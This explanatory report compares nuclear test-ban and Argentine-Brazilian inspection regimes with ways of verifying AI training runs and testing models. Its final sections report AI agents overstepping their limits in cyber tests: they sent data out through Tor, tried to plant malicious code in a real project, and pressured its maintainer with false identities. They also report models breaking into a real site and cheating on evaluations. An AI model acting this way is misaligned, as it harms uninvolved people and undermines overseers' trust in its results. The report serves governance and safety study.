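Partners in a laboratory check one another's equipment, while two nuclear organisations check whether governments keep their promises. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and nearly every country is a member. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has only those two countries as members and sends inspectors from each into the other's nuclear plants.

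### Four ways to detect an explosion

The test-ban treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. Its monitoring system will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete: 321 stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. The stations use four methods, which CTBTO (2026) lists in a fact sheet:

- Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Primary stations send data continuously, and auxiliary stations help to refine the location of an event.
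- Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. Sound travels so far under water that eleven stations are enough.
- Infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to test for radioactive gases such as xenon.

The first three methods show when and where an explosion happened and roughly how powerful it was. Only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear.

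| Type of facility | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 | Average data availability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles) |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | Not applicable |

The counts, from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), add up to 307 certified facilities. The CTBTO has since certified at least one more, an infrasound station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. A certified facility has met the technical specifications, but it can still break down or lose power. The last column, from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), is therefore a better guide to how much of the system works on a given day.

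### Who owns a station, and who pays for it

Under the treaty, the country that hosts or takes responsibility for a station also owns and operates it. The United States is responsible for the new Antarctic station. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes how a university team spent several years preparing, shipped about eight tons of supplies south, crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat and finished the installation in 20 days. The same team operates 21 other stations around the world.

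The CTBTO helps pay to run most types of station through contracts with their operators. For auxiliary seismic stations, however, the host pays for operation, repairs and security, and the CTBTO pays only to authenticate and transmit the data. The CTBTO acknowledges that many developing countries struggle with these costs. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have contributed to the upkeep of such stations. Two in Indonesia resumed operations in 2025, while those in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilise them. A government that accepts a free instrument may therefore have to pay for its repairs for decades.

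Customs rules can also keep a station from operating. The CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, but only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed agreements that exempt its equipment from taxes and duties, of which 42 are in force.

The CTBTO's budget was about $139 million in 2025, at its own exchange rate of one dollar to the euro, and is the same for 2026. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, about two-thirds of whom worked directly on verification. Members share the budget according to the United Nations' scale of contributions, in which the smallest share is 0.001 per cent. The poorest members therefore owe about $1,400 a year, a tiny fraction of CERN's minimum fee for associates. Even so, only 104 of the 187 members had paid their 2025 contributions in full by the end of the year. The CTBTO had received about 84 per cent of what members owed, down from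 about 95 per cent a year earlier.

### North Korea's test of September 2017

On 3 September 2017, at 03:30 Universal Time, the ground shook at North Korea's nuclear test site. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records what happened next:

1. The computers in Vienna detected the event automatically from the signals of 36 seismic stations and estimated its magnitude at 5.8. Member states could obtain the data immediately.
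2. About an hour later, members received the results of the first automatic analysis. More refined versions followed within four and six hours.
3. On 5 September, after analysts had examined the signals themselves, the CTBTO issued its Reviewed Event Bulletin. The analysts used 131 seismic stations, 90 of them auxiliary, along with two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. They raised the magnitude to 6.1 and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres.

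For North Korea's first test, in 2006, the equivalent area was 880 square kilometres, according to CTBTO. Precision improved partly because new stations had been added and partly because the 2017 explosion was much stronger. This matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors could search a ninth of that much more easily.

The CTBTO concluded that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion, but it did not call the explosion nuclear. To do that, it would have needed to detect radioactive material, most likely xenon seeping out through the rock. Its stations had detected xenon about 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test. In 2017 they found none, and by April 2018 they were unlikely to find any. They did record a smaller event eight and a half minutes after the explosion, probably caused by the underground cavity collapsing.

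Under the treaty, the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Norway's seismological institute, NORSAR, called the North Korean event of 3 September 2017 a nuclear test in its first report and estimated the yield at 120 kilotons (*Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, 2017). It later raised its magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1 and its yield estimate to 250 kilotons (*Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, 2017). The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.3 more than doubled the estimated yield. The US Geological Survey lists the event as a nuclear explosion of magnitude 6.3 (*M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion*, 2017). North Korea had announced the test, so the missing xenon caused little argument.

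### Raw data for every member

The CTBTO sends its members raw recordings as well as bulletins, about 36 gigabytes a day in total. Governments therefore don't have to trust its analysts, because any member can repeat the analysis, add data from its own instruments and disagree. AI testers have no comparable supply of shared raw data.

A dispute in 2026 showed that raw data can reveal an event without establishing its cause. In February the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China called the accusation groundless. A CTBTO station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests with a yield equivalent to about 500 tonnes of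 TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what caused them (CTBTO (2026)).

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises NORSAR's own analysis. NORSAR found a pattern that an explosion can produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar, especially when the evidence comes from a single good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Countries that did not want to rely on Washington's or Beijing's word therefore had an independent, though inconclusive, opinion to consider.

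The two cases also show that a host's importance depends on the event. In 2017, any one of the 131 seismic stations could have failed without changing the result. The 2020 event was far weaker, and without Kazakhstan's station outsiders would have had much less to analyse. A large network protects its members against the loss of any one host, but a host near a place of interest can be very hard to replace.

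#### Who can use the data

In mid-2025 the CTBTO had about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states. The other 34 members had no access, and the CTBTO says some of those with access made little use of it. The users mostly work at national data centres, which are institutes their governments have chosen to receive and analyse the data. A centre can be as small as Jamaica's, which is the earthquake unit of the University of the West Indies.

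The National Data Centres for All programme, launched in 2022, offers computers, software and training. The equipment goes mainly to least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. By the end of 2025 the programme had helped 17 countries set up or revive a data centre, most recently Somalia and Latvia, and had supplied equipment to 19. The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 data centre staff and station operators since 1999.

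These figures, like those for the astronomy schemes in Africa, measure what the organisers supplied. The CTBTO is still assessing how much the new centres use the data. The centres have a reason to stay open between nuclear tests, because the same recordings help with earthquakes and tsunamis. Cuba and Peru signed tsunami warning agreements with the CTBTO in 2025, bringing the number of countries with such agreements to 22.

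Some less-resourced countries also help to check the CTBTO itself. Six experts nominated by Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain evaluated a large trial of its data centre in 2024. The Auditor-General of Kenya is auditing the CTBTO's accounts for 2026 and 2027. In 2025, the CTBTO also helped experts from 16 countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Madagascar, to take part in its technical working group. Without that help, their governments might have had a seat in the group but no qualified expert to send.

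### What the missing ratifications prevent

The treaty has 187 signatories, and 178 of them have ratified it, but it isn't in force. All 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations must ratify it first. The treaty lacks ratification from nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The CTBTO is therefore formally still a preparatory commission and runs the monitoring system provisionally.

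The most serious consequence is that nobody can demand an on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test will be able to request an inspection, and the organisation's Executive Council will decide whether to approve it. Inspectors might have settled the dispute over the 2020 event, particularly if they had gone soon afterwards.

Inspections matter most for small or hidden explosions. A country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes, far below the 500 tonnes that the network can reliably identify.

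The CTBTO can only rehearse inspections. Its latest exercise, the first of its kind since 2014, ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). The teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). Namibia became host after Sri Lanka withdrew in February 2025. The inspectors in training come from 74 countries, so specialists from many of them could take part in a real inspection if the nine governments ever allowed one.

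### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil developed ways to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Neither accepted international inspection of all its plants, and each worried about the other's intentions. Both rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. After civilian governments replaced the military ones, the two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 the countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, to check that they did.

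Argentina and Brazil each give ABACC a list of their nuclear material and its locations. Brazilian inspectors then visit Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. They compare the operator's records with what they find, weigh and measure material, check seals and camera recordings, and take samples for analysis. In August 2025, ABACC taught 12 Brazilian inspectors about the surveillance systems in Argentine plants (ABACC, 2025). Some visits come at short notice or with no warning, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). An operator who can't predict a visit has to keep the plant and its records in order all the time.

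ABACC gives these totals for 2025:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Facilities under inspection | 75 |
| Inspections | 119 |
| Inspectors | 98 |
| Surveillance cameras | 45 |
| Samples taken | 45 |
| Nuclear material, in "significant quantities" | 4,780 |

A significant quantity is roughly enough material to make one bomb. Each facility had only about 1.6 inspections a year on average, so inspectors depend on records, seals and cameras the rest of the time. Argentina and Brazil fund and staff ABACC. Most of its 98 inspectors work for nuclear institutions in their own countries, and ABACC calls on them when it needs them, so it doesn't have to employ them all full time.

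#### The IAEA's part

Two friendly neighbours might cover for each other, so other governments wanted an outside check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides it through safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards covered 190 states in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). For 75 of these, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. That is harder than confirming that a country's declarations are correct, because the agency must also rule out hidden material.

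Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in December 1991. ABACC and the IAEA inspect the same plants and coordinate their work to avoid duplication, but each must reach its own conclusions. The two agencies' liaison committee met for the 24th time in November 2026. A joint course in December 2025 taught six inspectors from each agency how to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC (2025)).

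*Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (Kassenova, 2017) calls ABACC's role in strengthening confidence in the two programmes "indispensable". That is hard to prove, since the countries had begun to trust each other before they created the agency. Still, ABACC has survived many changes of government in both countries, and goodwill between two presidents would probably not have lasted as long.

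### Inspecting centrifuges behind screens

Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Brazil regards the centrifuge design as a commercial secret. In 2004 it argued for months with the IAEA about a new plant at Resende, where panels hid the machines. The settlement let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges.

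This can work because uranium is countable. Whatever happens inside the machines, the amounts entering and leaving must balance:

*F* = *P* + *W*

*x*<sub>F</sub>*F* = *x*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *x*<sub>W</sub>*W*

*F* is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, *P* the mass of the enriched product and *W* the mass of the waste. Each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The first equation balances the total uranium, and the second balances only the uranium-235. Inspectors can check both by weighing the containers and sampling their contents.

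Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and declares that the product contains 4 per cent uranium-235 and the waste 0.3 per cent. The equations give 111 kg of product and 889 kg of waste. If the inspectors find all the waste but only 100 kg of product, 11 kg is missing and the operator has to explain where it went. A much smaller gap would prove little, because measurements contain errors and some uranium always stays in the equipment.

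Inspectors can't use the equations to detect uranium that the operator never declared. Somebody could feed extra uranium through the same centrifuges and remove the product, and the declared material would still balance. This is why the IAEA wanted to see the pipes, where a hidden connection would show. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, since a few particles of highly enriched uranium would contradict a declared enrichment of 4 per cent. The screens make the inspectors' work harder and their conclusions somewhat less certain, but they let the operator keep the design secret. The Brazilian navy's technology centre and the company that runs Resende, which both have secrets to protect, helped give the 2025 course for inspectors.

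### Why the hosts agreed, and what AI lacks

Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection because each wanted to inspect the other. They had similar nuclear facilities and fears, and both had to admit foreign inspectors on the same terms. Inspection also made it easier for both to buy nuclear technology abroad.

A country that hosts a test-ban station gives up much less. The two facilities near Tsumeb in Namibia reveal little that the Namibian government would want to hide, and in return it gets equipment, training and data from stations in other countries. China, Russia and the United States also host stations, although China and the United States have never ratified the treaty and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Ratification would expose them to on-site inspections, so governments seem to accept sensors more readily than inspectors.

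Reciprocity is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for AI. The United States and China could each offer to open a data centre if the other did the same, but Kenya has no frontier training run to open in exchange. It would need another role, perhaps as an inspector whom both sides trust more than they trust each other.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the differences critics have raised. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, people disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly. Each of these differences weakens a condition that helped nuclear inspectors. The test-ban treaty forbids one kind of event that everyone can recognise, but no treaty defines which training runs are forbidden. Argentina and Brazil could admit inspectors to plants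 they controlled, but a government that wants inspectors in a private data centre needs a law, a contract or a willing company. Any "IAEA for AI" would need substitutes for these conditions.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because we also learn from knowing why a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI. One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, examines the 1946 American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and countries could reject an AI scheme for the same reason if it locked in one country's lead.

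Money and secrecy look like smaller obstacles. The CTBTO's annual budget is about 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The inspections at Resende show that inspectors can check a plant without learning how its most valuable machines work, if they can measure what goes in and out. Whether this is possible for a training run depends on whether computing has anything as easy to measure as uranium.

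### The four questions

| | Test-ban member | Argentina or Brazil in ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| What does it pay? | A share of the budget based on the UN scale, from about $1,400 a year, plus the upkeep of any auxiliary station it hosts | Money for the agency and the time of its inspectors |
| What does it see? | All the raw data and bulletins, if it has authorised users | The other country's nuclear plants, apart from screened equipment |
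| What work do others rely on? | Running stations, if it hosts any; sometimes evaluation, audit or training as inspectors | Inspecting the other country's plants |
| What does it decide? | Its own verdict on each event, and a part in setting the organisation's budget and policy | Half of the seats on the commission that directs the agency |

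## What can be checked in a training run, and by whom

Chip time is the closest equivalent to uranium in a training run. Inspectors can count chips, meter their electricity and estimate how many operations they performed, but the total doesn't show whether the chips trained a frontier model, forecast the weather or answered customers' questions. Outsiders therefore also need other evidence, collected at several points between the developer's first plans and the months after release.

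| Stage | What outsiders check | Evidence | Access and security | Skill and computing power | Could a second country repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plans | Whether the run is large enough for special rules | Planned chips, duration and data | A confidential filing | Arithmetic on a laptop | Yes, from the same filing |
| Chips and data centre | Whether the chips exist and worked as declared | Serial numbers, power readings, network records | Site visits that protect trade secrets | Hardware engineers; little computing | Yes, if the host admits its inspectors |
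| Intermediate versions | Whether the declared training produced the model; what it can already do | Saved weights, data, settings | The weights, in a sealed cluster | AI engineers; perhaps a thousand chips | Only in a cluster that all sides trust |
| Tests before release | What the model can do and how it behaves | Answers, and logs of its actions | Pre-release access; an isolated site for dangerous tests | Subject experts and native speakers; computing costs vary enormously | Often, if the test is harmless |
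| Safety documents | Whether the developer did what it promised | Test logs, risk reports, minutes | Confidential records | Auditors; almost no computing | Yes, from the same records |
| Incidents after release | What happened, and whether the fix works | Logs, complaints, victims' accounts | Logs that may contain personal data | Investigators with local knowledge; little computing | Partly, since the event may not recur |

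### Plans, chips and electricity

The European Union's AI Act already classifies models by the size of their training runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. A lower threshold, 10²³, helps identify general-purpose models. Grok 4's training run was about fifty times the higher threshold. An official in any country can check whether the declared chips, speed and duration are consistent with the declared total, but this check can't reveal an undeclared run.

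Inspectors looking for undeclared runs need to know which chips exist and who has them. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an international register that would follow each chip from the factory to its owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could then make suitable chips, so counting new chips looked feasible. Inspectors would visit a random sample and compare serial numbers with the register, a job that staff from any country could learn. Older chips are a gap in the scheme, because companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of them, many without the security features that Shavit's other checks need.

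Other researchers are trying to work out what the chips in a known building are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws, measured on an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timed fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which inspectors could later compare with the declared work. The device is still a schematic design, and it would not detect chips at another site. If such recordings revealed no trade secrets, many countries could analyse them, as they do with seismic data under the test-ban treaty.

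### Re-running samples of the training

Repeating a training run wouldn't produce the same model, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time and the differences grow as training continues. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an outsider therefore can't detect tampering by recomputing a model and looking for a mismatch. Repeating the run would also require a second data centre of the same size.

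A short stretch of training is much easier to reproduce. Shavit built his proposal on this fact:

1. At random moments, each chip records a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and practically any change to the data changes the code.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of all the weights at regular intervals.
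3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one.
4. In a sealed cluster of chips that both sides trust, they re-run a few segments of the transcript, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next.

The inspectors accept a segment if

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ < *ε*

where *W* is the saved set of weights at the end of the segment, *W*′ is the set they obtain by re-running it, and *ε* is a small allowance for rounding. The developer's data and weights never leave the cluster. The inspectors learn only whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the agreed rules.

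They don't need to re-run much. If a share *q* of the segments is invented, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Inspectors need to re-run 22 segments to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an invented one if a tenth of the segments are invented, and 230 if one in a hundred are. These figures assume that re-running an invented segment always exposes it, and that the developer must commit to the transcript before learning which segments the inspectors will choose.

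Even a small sample of a frontier run is a large computation. If the developer of a run the size of Grok 4's saved the model's weights 10,000 times, 22 of the segments between saves would contain about 1.1×10²⁴ operations. That would keep 1,000 H100 chips busy for six weeks at 30 per cent of their peak speed, and would cost about $2 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Shorter segments would cost less to check, but the developer would have to save more copies of the weights, and each copy can take up terabytes.

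The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Larger runs are easier to detect because they use more of the world's chips. Shavit's formula gives about 5,200 chip inspections a year for a run the size of Grok 4's among the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford counts. About five inspectors could do that at his rate of 1,000 chips each per year. This calculation assumes that every H100-equivalent is one chip and that each chip records a hash about every ten days.

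#### How far the methods have come

Nobody can yet verify a frontier run by re-running parts of it in a trusted data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this method could check practically all of a run's properties, including its data and settings, but puts the logging of weights on the chips themselves one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips can already prove some facts about their software to cloud customers. Proof that would withstand tampering by a government with physical access to the chips is still a long way off, though it is getting closer.

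The logic has become more precise since 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for a declaration. It must be faithful, so that the declared work produces the claimed result, and unique, so that nobody could practically produce it without doing that work. Re-running a segment tests the first condition directly. The second is harder to test, and Shavit acknowledged that the existing methods relied on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

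Researchers have also looked for checks that need less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) re-runs only a few segments of training but examines every segment for anomalies, such as an odd jump in the model's error. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, and tolerates small numerical differences because exact replay is difficult in training software built for speed.

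The most complete published test used tiny models. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,700 training runs by honest and dishonest scientists, and their system rejected at most 4.4 per cent of the honest runs. The models had 100,000 to 500,000 weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Re-running the chosen segments of a run took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The verifier also trained a complete model for comparison, which accounted for most of the computing, and the whole check used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining. For a frontier model, only re-running segments could be practical.

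A less-resourced country could supply some of the inspectors or help run the trusted cluster. A second country could repeat the check by drawing different segments, if the developer still had the saved weights. The developer would pay most of the other costs. Shavit thought companies would accept an extra 1 per cent on their computing bill much more readily than 20 per cent. On a $500 million run, those increases would be $5 million and $100 million.

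### Tests before release, and what they cost

Outsiders have much more experience testing models than verifying how developers trained them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. It sometimes receives intermediate versions, including a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before release. Early access matters more now because risks are "emerging earlier, during AI development itself", according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

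AISI does not appear to publish the price of any single evaluation. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported that building its first sets of tests had taken thousands of hours of staff time. A modest test suite would take less. Suppose a team in Nairobi writes 300 requests for help with frauds that are common in Kenya, puts each in English and Swahili, and gives each version to four models five times. That produces 12,000 answers. The prices below are assumptions, with labour at $25 an hour.

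| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating the requests | 300 hours | $7,500 |
| Running the models | 24 million tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million | $360 |
| Scoring, with two people reading each answer for two minutes | 800 hours | $20,000 |
| Engineering and analysis | 300 hours | $7,500 |
| Total | | $35,360 |

The minimum annual fee for an associate member of CERN would pay for about thirty such suites. Almost all the money pays for people, and about 1 per cent pays for computing. The team could save on scoring by having a model grade the answers and checking a sample by hand, though a model that understands Swahili poorly may also make mistakes when grading it.

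A suite of this size can detect only fairly large differences. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* requests, the margin of error is about

2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that refuses 80 per cent of 300 requests, the margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points. If the team treated the English and Swahili answers as independent, it would need a gap of more than about 6.5 points to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. Making each request five times reduces the randomness in the answers, but it doesn't make the 300 requests more representative. If teams in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each wrote 300 requests, the margin of error for Swahili would halve.

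The costs are very different when testers run the model as an agent, giving it tools and letting it work on a task for hours. One attempt may use millions of tokens. If each attempt uses 50 million tokens at $2 per million, a hundred attempts cost $10,000, or $100,000 with ten times the budget per attempt. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so the larger budget may change the result. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded institute that stops its tests early could therefore report that a model lacks an ability when the agent only ran out of budget.

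Old tests are getting cheaper to run, but they also become too easy, so testers have to keep paying for harder ones, which partly offsets the saving. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

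### Safety documents and incident reports

Safety documents take few resources to check but are hard to obtain in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making outside auditors independent of developers by having a US clearinghouse accredit them and assign them to companies. This would stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, and the same principle could apply to auditors from several countries.

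Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. An auditor working inside a company still needs the right to choose which records to read and a standard to compare them with.

After release, investigators rely mainly on logs and on reports from people the model has affected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The developer usually holds the logs but may not know about the harm. If criminals use a model to defraud people in Mombasa, the police and the mobile-money company there will have evidence that a developer in California lacks, and each side will need the other's records to work out what happened.

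### Work that countries can divide

Countries can most easily divide work that one team can do alone and another can check, like the separable contributions at SESAME. Tests of languages and local misuse are the place to start, because they mainly require people who know the place being studied. AISI has published RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. Other teams could extend a test like this to languages its designers don't speak, without any developer having to hand over its weights.

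A second team can also do useful work by repeating someone else's test. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that two computers can produce identical output from the same model if the verifier knows certain settings. The second team could therefore check for identical answers when testing an open-weight model. With a closed model, the company controls the settings and may update the model between tests, so the teams can only compare how often the model refuses or succeeds.

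Scoring and log review take many hours of careful reading, which a country with educated people but little computing power can provide. Reading the logs matters because scores can mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A reader of the logs can see that an agent found the answer by a route the test was not meant to allow, while the score records only a success. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the log. Two countries could read the same logs separately and compare their findings before discussing them. But logs of dangerous tests can contain dangerous information, so countries would have to share only harmless logs.

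### What open-weight models reveal

Without asking the developer, a country can test an open-weight model, publish everything, including the answers, and find out whether the model's safeguards survive further training. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models worked as a safeguard, but may not work after further training.

Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it trailed the leading US closed models at cyber tasks.

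A country that tests the newest open-weight models learns roughly what closed models could do about half a year ago. It also learns what anyone with enough hardware can do with these models now, which may matter more to a small country's police and banks. If an open-weight model succeeds at a dangerous task, newer closed models can probably do it too, though their safeguards may stop most users.

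A failure is less informative, because tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. Success in one setting also may not carry over to another. An open-weight model's failure is even weaker evidence about a different and newer model. Its answers don't show how a closed model's filters work, how often that model refuses in Swahili, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Checking those things requires access to the closed model.

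Cost is another limit. Small open-weight models run on ordinary servers, but the largest need computing power on the scale of a supercomputer. Most countries would have to rent chips abroad, paying in foreign currency and depending on another country's export rules.

### Why weights and dangerous tests are hard to spread

A stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled, so each new site that holds the weights adds a risk of a leak that can't be undone. If, for illustration, each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, ten sites have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. This is why developers would rather have inspectors come to where the weights are already held than send them copies.

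Visitors also need secure accounts. RUSI, a British defence research institute, studied the security of outside evaluators' access to frontier models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, RUSI found the ability to change a model's internals especially dangerous, because an intruder could corrupt the model without anyone noticing. RUSI also found no standard procedure for withdrawing access, so evaluators might keep it long after their work ended. An international team whose members change every year would need such a procedure from the start.

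Tests of whether a model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks are also difficult to share because testers may need secret information to judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. AISI gives this as one reason for having state bodies do the work. A detailed record of a successful test could also help an attacker. Sharing only the conclusion is safer, but then other countries have to trust whoever ran the test. Testers also often need a version of the model without its usual filters, which makes the testing site a possible source of harm.

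### When agents under test acted against real people

AISI discovered this in July 2026, while running a cyber test on seven models, with 122 runs in total. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 actions beyond the agents' task in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

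In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities it had created to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

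AISI itself had connected the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agents ran, to the internet, so the agents had not broken out. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. They apparently did so because it seemed a way to complete the task, though AISI could not tell when they understood that the people were real. In some runs, faulty instructions had led an agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so that can't be the whole explanation.

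Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from AISI itself. The British government did not make its staff available to Scientific American for comment. AISI planned an independent review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. About two months later, on 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, having made the changes it had promised. They are described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and in the incident report:

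| Weakness in July | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access so that they could download tools | Staff must justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what agents can reach |
| General security monitoring noticed the activity only afterwards | Dedicated monitoring watches each test as it runs and can block an action |
| The test relied partly on agents staying within their task, and some instructions were faulty | Designers assume that an agent may exceed its task, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the intended solution works |

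OpenAI reported a similar incident in which a testing company, Irregular, mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. A target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the tests. Newer models need at least as much care, since AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

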